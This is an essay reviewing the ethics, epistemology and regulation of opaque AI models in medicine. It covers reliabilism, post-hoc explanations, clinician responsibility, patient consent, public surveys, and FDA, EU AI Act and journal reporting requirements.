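In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend opaque models by appealing to reliabilism rather than to the comparison with drugs. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people don't know how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is correct if a reliable algorithm calculated it, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

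They call this version computational reliabilism, and list four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

- its outputs match known solutions and experimental data
- its results reflect the thing it models and not some quirk of the model
- it, or the methods behind it, have a history of success
- experts in the field endorse it

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace this evidence. If a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to untested post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to the interpretable models that Rudin recommends, because they need no second algorithm. Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, saying in one place that reliability doesn't require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary to establish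 reliability.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which cases "usually" covers. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later defence of the theory, defines reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record. Zech's pneumonia network had an excellent record on pooled patients from two hospital systems, but it was much less accurate in Indiana. A doctor in Indiana who relied on the pooled figure would have had a justified belief about the pooled patients, but not about their own.

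*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) applies this objection to disagreements between a doctor and a model. Reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but which one that is can depend on the group of patients used to compare them. Here is an invented example for an 84-year-old patient with kidney disease.

| Patients compared | Number | Model right | Doctors right |
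|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 90% | 85% |
| Over 80 | 800 | 78% | 84% |
| Over 80 with kidney disease | 20 | 85% | 80% |

The model is better overall, the doctors are better with patients over 80, and the model seems better with patients over 80 who also have kidney disease. The last group is the most similar to the patient, but 17 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 97%. Narrowing the group makes the comparison more relevant but weakens the evidence, and reliabilism provides no rule for when to stop.

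London points out that drug trials have the same problem, because real patients often differ from the people in the trials. But a doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug from the blood can lower the dose for a patient with kidney disease, even if the trial excluded such patients. With an unexplained output such as the image marker I87, she has no comparable way to reason from the patients in the record to her own patient. This seems the best objection to acting on an output because of its reliability alone, and it matters most for unusual patients.

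*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to teams of a person and an AI. It treats complementarity, in which the team does better than either member alone, as one sign that the team's conclusions are reliable. Judging the team fits clinical practice better than judging the software by itself, but a team's record also depends on the people in it, so a hospital with less experienced radiologists can't assume that it will match MASAI's results.

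### Explanations for one patient at a time

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods of explaining individual outputs can't help a doctor who is unsure whether a model's record covers her patient. Holm (2023) calls their position the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. They give two reasons. First, a heat map doesn't show what the model found in the highlighted area, so the doctor assumes it found whatever she would have looked for herself. Second, as Rudin also argues, an approximate explanation may be wrong about this patient. They therefore want developers to validate models thoroughly in many different populations, and to use explanations only for building and checking the models.

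Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. It can give users functional understanding, which is the ability to predict how changing the inputs would change the output. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. In another study, radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with heat maps than with the model's output alone, and they were better at judging whether the model was right.

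Defenders of acting on unexplained outputs also point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, yet people routinely rely on them. That is true, but a colleague's reasons usually come with other safeguards. Another doctor can question her, and she risks her reputation if she is often wrong.

Fleisher offers a better comparison, between explanation methods and idealised scientific theories. Holm's example of such a theory is the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but the law still explains why pressure builds up in a sealed container of gas when it gets hot. Physicists can rely on the law because they know when it fails, for example at very high pressure, but nobody tells doctors when a heat map fails. Holm accepts that explanation methods would have to meet the standards of a well-tested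 scientific model, but thinks it is too early to say that they never will.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The lung study shows that radiologists did better on average with heat maps. A supporter of the Validation View can accept this result, because it describes the track record of radiologists using heat maps, and can treat the heat map as part of the system under test. The result doesn't justify concluding that a particular output is right because its heat map looks sensible. And since heat maps that exposed a biased model gave little protection to the clinicians in Jabbour's study, a hospital can't assume that heat maps that help with one task will help with another.

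### What a clinician must add to the output

Holm argues that an output can't settle what to do, however accurate it is, because a decision also depends on what the patient values. Durán and Jongsma think that reliability justifies believing an output, but they agree that it doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

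The disagreement can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability of infection, B the benefit of early antibiotics to an infected baby and H the harm to an uninfected one. Treating is better on average if

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H)

A doctor who thinks the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm will treat any baby with a risk above 10%. A doctor who thinks it is four times the harm will wait until the risk exceeds 20%. If the algorithm predicts a risk of 15%, the first doctor will treat the baby and the second will wait, even if both fully believe the prediction.

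A fully transparent algorithm would leave them in the same position, so this is an argument against letting software make decisions, not against opacity. Opacity becomes a problem when the software recommends a treatment instead of predicting a risk. Véliz and colleagues describe a doctor who consults an algorithm that recommends chemotherapy for a patient. The recommendation may assume that a longer life is worth a great deal of pain, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find out whether it does. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such a system should rank several treatments and that the patient should also hear about their risks and side effects. But a ranking still contains a judgement about what matters. The system would be safer if it predicted survival, pain and side effects separately for each treatment and let the patient and the doctor weigh them.

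In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI becomes more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's, unless something outweighs that obligation. The reference-group problem above limits this obligation, because a doctor often can't know whether she or the AI is more reliable for her patient.

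Deferring to an opaque model can also keep a doctor from learning, even when the model is right. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who disagrees with a transparent model about a treatment. She sees that the model took account of the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. They concede that this patient would have done equally well if the doctor had obeyed an opaque model. But she can use what she learned with other patients, and it might help her catch the model in a mistake. Lim and colleagues present this as one reason to prefer transparent models, though an opaque model's greater accuracy could outweigh it.

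### Who answers for harm

Some writers fear that opaque models will leave nobody responsible for mistakes. They reason that people are responsible only for what they understand, that doctors don't understand these models, and that doctors therefore can't be responsible for the results. Durán and Jongsma reject the first premise. Doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could explain in detail how a scanner works.

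The reply shows that a doctor can be responsible for relying on something she doesn't fully understand, but not that she is responsible for every error. A radiologist can often tell when a scan is blurred, but she may have no way to tell when a risk score is wrong. It seems fair to blame her for using the score on patients for whom nobody had tested it, or for ignoring symptoms that contradicted it. If she did neither, more of the responsibility belongs to the developer, who could have tested the model for shortcuts, and to the hospital, which could have checked it on its own patients before buying it.

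This division of responsibility works only if the hospital and the developer accept their share. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes the allocation of professional and legal responsibility as not yet fully resolved. Until it is, asking doctors to remain "in the loop" may mainly give others someone to blame.

### What a patient needs to hear

Holm tests the Validation View with a case from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can say that the system has an excellent record, but not why it ranks this operation above a less drastic one. Holm argues that this information isn't enough for shared decision-making, in which the doctor and patient discuss the evidence and choose together. He does not claim that every medical decision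 needs an explanation.

When the woman asks "Why this operation?", she may want to know how the software arrived at its ranking, which nobody can tell her. More likely, she wants to know why she should expect to do better with this operation than with another. Evidence about similar patients who had each operation could answer that, even if nobody can explain the software. Knowing that the system is right 90% of the time isn't enough, because that figure averages over many patients and treatments. If no evidence comparing the operations exists for women like her, the doctor has to tell her.

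Prince and Savulescu describe an easier choice. A woman has had pelvic pain for ten years, and an opaque system recommends a medication plan. In trials, the system's plans substantially reduced pain in 70% of patients. Her doctor prefers a treatment he can explain, which has a 50% chance of success. He tells her about both and lets her decide. She may reasonably choose the better odds, or she may want an explanation after ten years without one. Her consent is informed because she knows the explanation is missing.

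The cases suggest that when an unexplained output could change an important decision, a doctor should tell the patient that software contributed to the advice, that nobody can explain how it produced its answer, how well it has done in similar patients, and what the alternatives are. A patient doesn't need this much detail about software that only sharpens a scan.

### Prince and Savulescu's conditions

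Prince and Savulescu reject both a general ban on black box models and a general permission. Their position has two parts:

- **Necessary:** the model must be accurate and reliable.
- **Usually needed as well:** further reasons that depend on the decision, such as how serious the consequences are, whether the model is biased, how urgent the case is and how far a person is involved.

Prince and Savulescu (2026) argue that explainability counts in a model's favour but isn't required. In a short summary of their article, they also mention patient consent and regulatory oversight. They don't give a formula for weighing these considerations because they think the right balance depends on the case.

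How accurate a system needs to be depends on its purpose. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* cites interviews in which some practitioners said that a system for pointing out suspicious areas on an image needn't be very accurate, since a pathologist would look at those areas anyway. A system that chose treatments with nobody checking would need to be much more accurate.

It is harder to say how much protection a doctor's own reasoning provides. In another of Prince and Savulescu's cases, an opaque system predicts that a woman has a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months and recommends beta blockers. Her doctor can't explain the prediction, but he points to her jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing, and considers the advice justified. If those symptoms are enough to justify the drug, the system only drew his attention to them. Otherwise, his account may make the prediction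 sound better supported than it is.

A doctor's reasoning is a check on the system's advice only if it sometimes leads the doctor to reject that advice. Doctors can often find something in a patient's history that fits a prediction, much as ChatGPT-5 found medical arguments for wrong exam answers. A hospital could test whether its doctors do this by giving them some deliberately altered predictions and counting how many they justify.

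### Whether an unexplained prediction is a scientific finding

A researcher doesn't have to treat anyone on the strength of an output, so it matters less if she is wrong for a while. But she wants to add to what people know, and a prediction alone may not do that. Some argue that science aims to explain, so a prediction without a mechanism isn't yet a finding. Lithium is a good counterexample, because finding that it stabilises mood would still have been a discovery if nobody had ever looked for the reason.

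Lithium's effect counted as a discovery because other doctors could state the claim, give lithium to their own patients and find out whether it was true. By that standard, the slurred downstroke in the ECG is a candidate finding even though its cause is uncertain. I87 is a weaker candidate because nobody can yet measure it without the model.

Even the claim that data contain information about an outcome needs care. Lim and colleagues cite the networks that recognised race from X-rays as a sign that medical images contain previously unknown factors, but part of what the networks detected seems to come from how hospitals take the X-rays.

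In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Their argument depends on three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** people who can get an answer from a tool tend to overestimate how well they understand the subject themselves.
- **Exploratory breadth:** scientists may think that they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit the tool.
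- **Objectivity:** they may think that the tool has no point of view, although its data and design reflect the choices of the people who made it.

One concern is that if many laboratories adopt the same tools, they will ask similar questions in similar ways, and fewer people will be able to notice what they have all missed.

The search by Holland's team shows how the second illusion could arise. Its more than 600,000 tests could be mistaken for an exhaustive search, although every test compared a feature from a scan, a report or a laboratory result with a diagnosis code. They could not have found a cause of disease that hospitals don't record. The team did not make this mistake, and described its results as hypotheses. Messeri and Crockett warn about what may happen, but they do not measure whether it has happened. Showing that understanding had declined would require a way to measure it,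 such as comparing how well researchers with and without AI can predict the result of a new experiment.

Critics of this warning can reply that AI may also increase understanding. Lim and colleagues describe a model that predicted outcomes for patients whose hearts had stopped and who were treated by circulating and oxygenating their blood outside the body. The model linked creatinine, a measure of kidney function, to the outcome in some of these patients, and researchers then included creatinine in a new score for choosing whom to treat. They could see what the model had used, but Delavari's and Obermeyer's groups had to do much further work to get something similar from opaque networks.

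London's account of the history of medicine suggests another reply, that scientists can overestimate their understanding without AI. An unexplained prediction at least isn't presented as an explanation, whereas surgeons who performed radical mastectomies had a detailed but false explanation for what they did.

Neither reply addresses how much faster a search can find associations than researchers can investigate them. Holland's search produced 4,463 associations. Many overlap, but a team investigating one a month would need about 370 years to get through them all, and the next search will add more before then. Choosing which to follow up is therefore part of the scientific work, and a journal could encourage it by asking for at least one independent measurement before it publishes a list of new markers.

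### An alarm that a blood test can check

Suppose a model flags patients who may have undiagnosed diabetes, and nobody can explain why it flags them. As in the earlier worked example, 100 of 10,000 patients have the condition, and the model flags 1,070 patients, 80 of them correctly. A blood test costs $10 and does no harm.

Testing everyone with an alarm would cost $10,700, or about $134 for each case found. The doctor only needs to believe that a flagged patient is worth testing, not that the patient has diabetes, and the model's record is enough for that. After the test, she bases her diagnosis on the patient's blood sugar. She can truthfully tell the patient that software suggested a check and that the blood test will show whether the patient has diabetes.

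If the blood test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people, about ten of the 990 patients with false alarms will test positive, so she should repeat a positive test before starting treatment. The test also doesn't help the 20 patients with diabetes whom the model missed. If most of them belong to one group, the model may be diverting care from that group. The hospital can check this by testing a random sample of patients without alarms, even if no one can explain the model.

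### An alarm that calls for surgery

Suppose an opaque model selects 100 women with no detectable cancer and recommends removing both breasts to prevent it. Its developers say that 60 of the 100 would otherwise develop breast cancer. No current test can confirm whether any one of these women would, and the operation is irreversible.

If the claim is true and all 100 women have surgery, 40 of them will have had it needlessly, and nobody will ever know which 40. A false claim would be worse. If only 20 of the women would have developed cancer, the hospital's records would look almost the same, with 100 operations and hardly any breast cancer afterwards, so the model would seem successful whether or not it worked. Evidence for the claim has to come from women who did not have the operation, either in a randomised trial or in a study that follows flagged women under close monitoring.

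An explanation would be most useful here if it named something a doctor could check. If the model had detected signs of an inherited *BRCA1* mutation, a genetic test could confirm it, and the woman could then rely on decades of research on carriers instead of on the model. A heat map over part of a mammogram would give her nothing comparable to check.

Without a checkable reason or a trial, the output could justify more frequent scans, but not surgery. If a good trial had shown that flagged women lived longer with the operation than with monitoring, London's argument would apply, and it would be wrong to withhold the operation only because nobody could explain the model. Each woman would still have to decide whether the benefit made the operation worth having.

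Urgency can strengthen the case for acting on an unexplained output, because the harm from waiting may also be irreversible. If a model predicts that an injured patient is bleeding internally and will die before anyone can scan him, a surgeon may have to act on weaker evidence than she would accept for a planned operation.

Many decisions fall between the blood test and the mastectomy. An implanted defibrillator is invasive, but surgeons can remove it, and the people whom Obermeyer's model flags can first wear a heart-monitoring patch. If the patch records a dangerous rhythm, their doctors have a reason to treat them that doesn't depend on the model. If it records none, the doctors learn less, because a heart that beats normally for a few weeks may still fail months later.

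## What clinicians, patients and regulators require

A doctor who is willing to act on an unexplained score must still follow the law, and her patients may have different views. When researchers have asked the public to choose between accuracy and explanation, most people have chosen accuracy for medical decisions. Nearly all regulators want evidence of performance, but they differ on when they also want an explanation.

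### What the public chooses

In 2019, two British citizens' juries considered how to trade accuracy against explanation in AI. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear from experts for several days and then vote. Each jury had 18 members, who compared three imaginary AI systems in which more accuracy came with less explanation. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as much for job applications and criminal justice. One of their reasons was that people can learn from an explanation and improve their prospects, which applies more to a rejected job applicant than to a stroke patient, who mainly needs the right diagnosis.

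Thomas Ploug and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They had about 1,000 Danish adults choose between systems that differed in six respects, including accuracy. Respondents cared most that a doctor kept final responsibility, followed by explainability and then testing for discrimination.

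An American study published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026 found a larger role for accuracy. It measured how particular features changed people's choices, instead of asking them what they valued. Accuracy outweighed every other feature, including FDA approval, certification, a clinician's presence and representative data, according to the University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now* (2026). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI.

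In Britain, Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes three workshops that Ipsos ran for the Health Foundation in March and April 2026, with 78 participants in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Participants put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. They would therefore wait for a better system, but the finding does not show whether they would give up an explanation to get one.

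The Danish and American results may conflict less than they seem to, because the weight people give a feature depends on how much the options differ on it. Accuracy will hardly affect the choice between a system that is right 94% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time, but it will probably decide the choice if the figures are 70% and 95%.

All these exercises also share the weakness that participants had to take the stated accuracy as true, which real patients can't do. Epic's sepsis model, for instance, did worse in Michigan than the company had claimed. One reason to want an explanation is that it might expose an overstated claim, and a survey that guarantees the accuracy removes that reason.

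### What clinicians want and what they do

There is less evidence on clinicians. Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed a small group of clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which patient characteristics had driven a prediction, so that they could compare these with their own judgement. The request is reasonable, but experiments give little reason to think that clinicians who ask for explanations will use them well. Heat maps gave the clinicians in Jabbour's study little protection from a biased model. A preference for accuracy doesn't guarantee that people will use accurate predictions well either, since the radiologists in Agarwal's study gave AI predictions too little weight.

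Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and patients rarely face the choice they are asked about, because hospitals choose the software and few patients hear how accurate it is. A person who prefers the more accurate system in a survey may still refuse an operation that nobody can explain to her. Surveys are better evidence of what people would accept as a fair policy than of what they would do in a consulting room.

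### The American test for unregulated software

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of the software that advises health professionals. The agency sets out its current reading of the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the full text. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can see from it which products the FDA intends to pursue. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet all four of these criteria:

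1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from a system such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

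The first criterion excludes most of the models in the earlier sections, because they analyse retinal photographs, X-rays, CT scans or ECGs. It would probably also exclude a commercial version of the rare-disease system, since the FDA counts a filtered table of genetic variants as a pattern. The third and fourth criteria exclude sepsis alarms. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act at once has no time to review anything, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

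Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) compares the revised guidance with the 2022 version. The FDA moved its objection to time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth, but its overall approach is the same, and it still hasn't defined "time-critical".

### How the FDA applies the test to opaque models

A complex or proprietary model can still meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers describe four things in plain language: what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is known or missing about the particular patient. The description of how they built and tested it should cover the general method, the training data and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the patients studied resemble her own.

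A developer could supply most of this for a neural network. The hard part is the individual patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's record and latest mammography report, then lists options for follow-up. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Its purpose is clear and the decision isn't urgent, but it still fails, for three reasons:

- Doctors can't tell which information from the record it uses.
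- They can't see how the cases were distributed between sites and kinds of patient, or whether the test data were independent.
- They have no information about the key variables behind a recommendation.

The third reason implies that an unexplained output should fail the test. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reads the guidance similarly and warns that the more of a black box the software is to doctors, the greater the risk that the FDA will treat it as a device.

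A developer might try to meet the FDA's criterion by adding a list of Shapley values. The FDA doesn't set a test of whether such a list is faithful to the model, so a plausible but wrong list could satisfy the wording. The criterion also concerns only what the software enables doctors to do, whether or not they do it. CORA gave physicians much of what the FDA asks for by showing its sources, but seeing them often didn't protect physicians from its mistakes.

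A product that fails the test can still be sold, but it is a device and must follow the usual device rules, which for many products include FDA review before sale. In effect, an explanation can take the place of a regulator's review under American law.

### What heart devices must disclose

FDA (2022) created a category for software that predicts heart problems from vital signs, and Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210* reproduces the requirements. The manufacturer must give the FDA a full description of its algorithms, validate them on independent data, and report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. The label for users must state:

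- how long before an event the warning comes
- the key assumptions in the calculation
- the expected performance in every intended population and setting
- the age, sex, race or ethnicity and condition of the patients in the validation study

So the regulator learns how the algorithm works in general and the doctor learns how well it performs, but neither has to learn why it gave a particular patient a particular score.

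The FDA has also authorised software that uses machine learning to read ECGs. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN230003)* describes Viz HCM, which looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. In its order classifying the software as a moderate-risk device, the FDA says doctors should not rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis, or to rule out follow-up. A positive result is a reason to investigate, like the diabetes alarm that a blood test can check. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists related types of software, including ones for low ejection fraction and the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

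The FDA may ask for more standardized disclosure in future. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft from the agency, includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's agenda, below its main priorities.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union regulates medical AI through both its medical device rules and the AI Act of 2024. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, three of its articles matter most here.

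Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its users, meaning hospitals or clinicians rather than patients, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. "Interpret" could mean knowing what a 4% risk refers to, or knowing why the system put this patient's risk at 4%. The Act requires information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable", which suggests that an opaque model with good instructions can comply.

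Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Like the American test, it concerns what people are able to do. A doctor may have the power to overrule a score but no evidence for deciding when to do so.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but only if the decision involves a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as software for emergency triage or for pricing health insurance. Most medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead, so Article 86 doesn't cover them. The right is therefore narrower than Ankolekar suggests in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, which treats the Act as a legal basis for patients to ask for explanations of AI-driven recommendations. Where Article 86 applies, the hospital must explain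 the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the model's calculation.

Patients may also turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right to information about the logic behind decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that a human doctor usually makes the final decision, so the oversight that protects patients can also weaken their claim to an explanation. However, in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counted as an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A court might treat a medical risk score the same way if a hospital followed it almost automatically, but this is uncertain.

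### Which date applies to medical devices

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to a summary of the amended law by IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, the duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The later date normally applies to medical devices, and Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* gives the same date. Team-NB represents the notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before sale in Europe. It complains that legislators let almost two years pass without setting up procedures for authorising these bodies under the AI Act, and that one more year doesn't make up for the delay.

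A device that also falls under Annex III could face the earlier date. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that some medical devices may fall under that annex, and emergency triage software is the most likely case.

The deal of 7 May 2026 left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, so the 2028 date stands unless legislators change it. In December 2025 the European Commission had proposed moving the device regulations to Section B, as Osborne Clarke explains. Under Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, that would have meant no high-risk requirements for devices unless the Commission later imposed them by a separate act. The European Parliament supported a similar move in March 2026. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* calls the matter settled, but the Commission's proposal was part of a wider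 revision of the device rules, and legislators could still reopen the question there.

### What journals ask of a prediction study

A researcher who publishes a prediction model but doesn't sell it is subject to guidelines more than laws. The main one is *TRIPOD+AI*, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024 for studies that develop or test prediction models in health care. It applies equally to a five-input regression and a deep network.

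Authors should report where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing values and how they divided patients between training and testing. They should describe any differences between the two groups, give performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and explain how they chose any threshold. They should also provide the model or state what restricts access to it. Obermeyer's team, which withheld its weights because of privacy law, could meet this last requirement by stating that reason.

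No item on the checklist requires a reason for an individual prediction. The checklist also sets no minimum accuracy, so a poor model can comply if its authors describe it fully. But it does give readers a way to catch the failures that audits found. If Zech's pneumonia network came with a table of disease rates by hospital, a reader could suspect the shortcut without knowing anything about the network's calculations.

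*CONSORT-AI* (2020), an extension of the CONSORT reporting guideline for randomised trials, recommends that trial reports include any analysis of the software's errors and state the version tested. A hospital can then check whether the evidence is about the version it owns.

### What drug regulators ask of AI-derived evidence

Drug companies can use AI to choose patients for a trial or to measure its results, and regulators then have to decide whether to believe the evidence. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, sets out seven steps:

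1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define its context of use, meaning its exact role and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
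7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

In the FDA's main example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model identifies low-risk participants who can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. If the model alone decides, its influence is high and a mistake could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence. The company would need much less evidence if every participant stayed in hospital anyway. The FDA's draft does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs, where a bad suggestion normally fails in later experiments.

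The European Medicines Agency (EMA) goes further on explanation, stating in a 2024 reflection paper that it prefers models that people can interpret. It accepts a black box if the developer shows that interpretable models perform poorly or aren't robust enough. The developer should then supply explanations such as Shapley values where possible. Apart from the exception for black boxes, this is close to Rudin's position.

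The agency has already accepted evidence from one such tool, AIM-NASH, which helps a pathologist score liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a fatty liver disease. Its medicines committee based its March 2025 opinion on the tool's performance. Readings by one pathologist using the tool varied less than consensus readings by three pathologists, the usual method.

### Explanation, performance or both

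| Rule | Must someone explain an individual output? | Must someone show performance? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | Yes, including the key variables | Developers describe it to doctors; the FDA doesn't review it |
| US rule for predictive heart devices | No | Yes, to the FDA and on the label |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Only as far as users need to interpret it | Yes |
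| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, but the decision and not the calculation | No, other articles cover this |
| *TRIPOD+AI* | No | Authors report it, with no minimum |
| FDA draft on drug evidence | No, but the company describes the model and its development | Yes, in proportion to risk |
| EMA reflection paper | Where possible, if the model is a black box | Yes |

Performance is the common requirement. The American exemption, which concerns what a doctor can review, and Article 86, which concerns what a patient can ask for afterwards, come closest to requiring an explanation. None of these rules requires a test of whether an explanation matches how the system produced its output, so a well-presented explanation that had nothing to do with the output could still pass.

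### One heart-risk score in a study and at the bedside

A team that builds an opaque score for the risk of sudden death from ECGs, as Obermeyer's did, can start by running it on old recordings, which changes nobody's treatment. At this stage, nobody has to explain individual scores. The team needs ethical approval and lawful access to the data, and a journal may expect the paper to follow *TRIPOD+AI*. The AI Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research.

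If a drug company enrols only patients with high scores in a trial of a new heart drug, the FDA would want to know how much depends on the score. A mistake here would mostly mean enrolling people at lower risk, which would weaken the trial. If the company used the score to decide who could skip heart monitoring after a dose, a mistake could be fatal, so the company would need far better evidence for the same software. If a trial used the score to decide who receives a defibrillator, the score would be an experimental device, and the team would probably need the FDA's permission before starting the trial.

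When used at the bedside in the United States, the score is a medical device because it analyses an ECG, and even a perfect explanation of it would not change that. Software that measured only the slurred downstroke, using a one-line formula, would still fail the first criterion because the FDA counts measuring a heartbeat's waveform as analysing a pattern. The manufacturer would therefore have to show how well the score performs. Under rules like those for predictive heart devices, it would also have to state the expected performance for American patients, which matters because the Swedish cut-off flagged a much larger share of ECGs in America.

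Suppose the team replaces the ECG with weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The FDA gives nearly identical software as an example of what it does not intend to regulate, provided doctors can review the basis for its output. If the team adds genetic variants with no established relevance, or predicts events within the next 24 hours, the FDA does intend to regulate the software as a device. The software should also fail the exemption if it combines the four original inputs in a network that does not show which ones mattered.

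In Europe, software whose score informs a decision about a defibrillator would need a notified body's assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act from 2 August 2028. The hospital would receive instructions stating the score's accuracy and limits, and would have to put a competent person in charge of its use. A patient who asked why her score was high would have no right to an answer under Article 86, unless the hospital was using the software for emergency triage. Her doctor would still have to tell her about the risks of the operation and the alternatives before she could consent.
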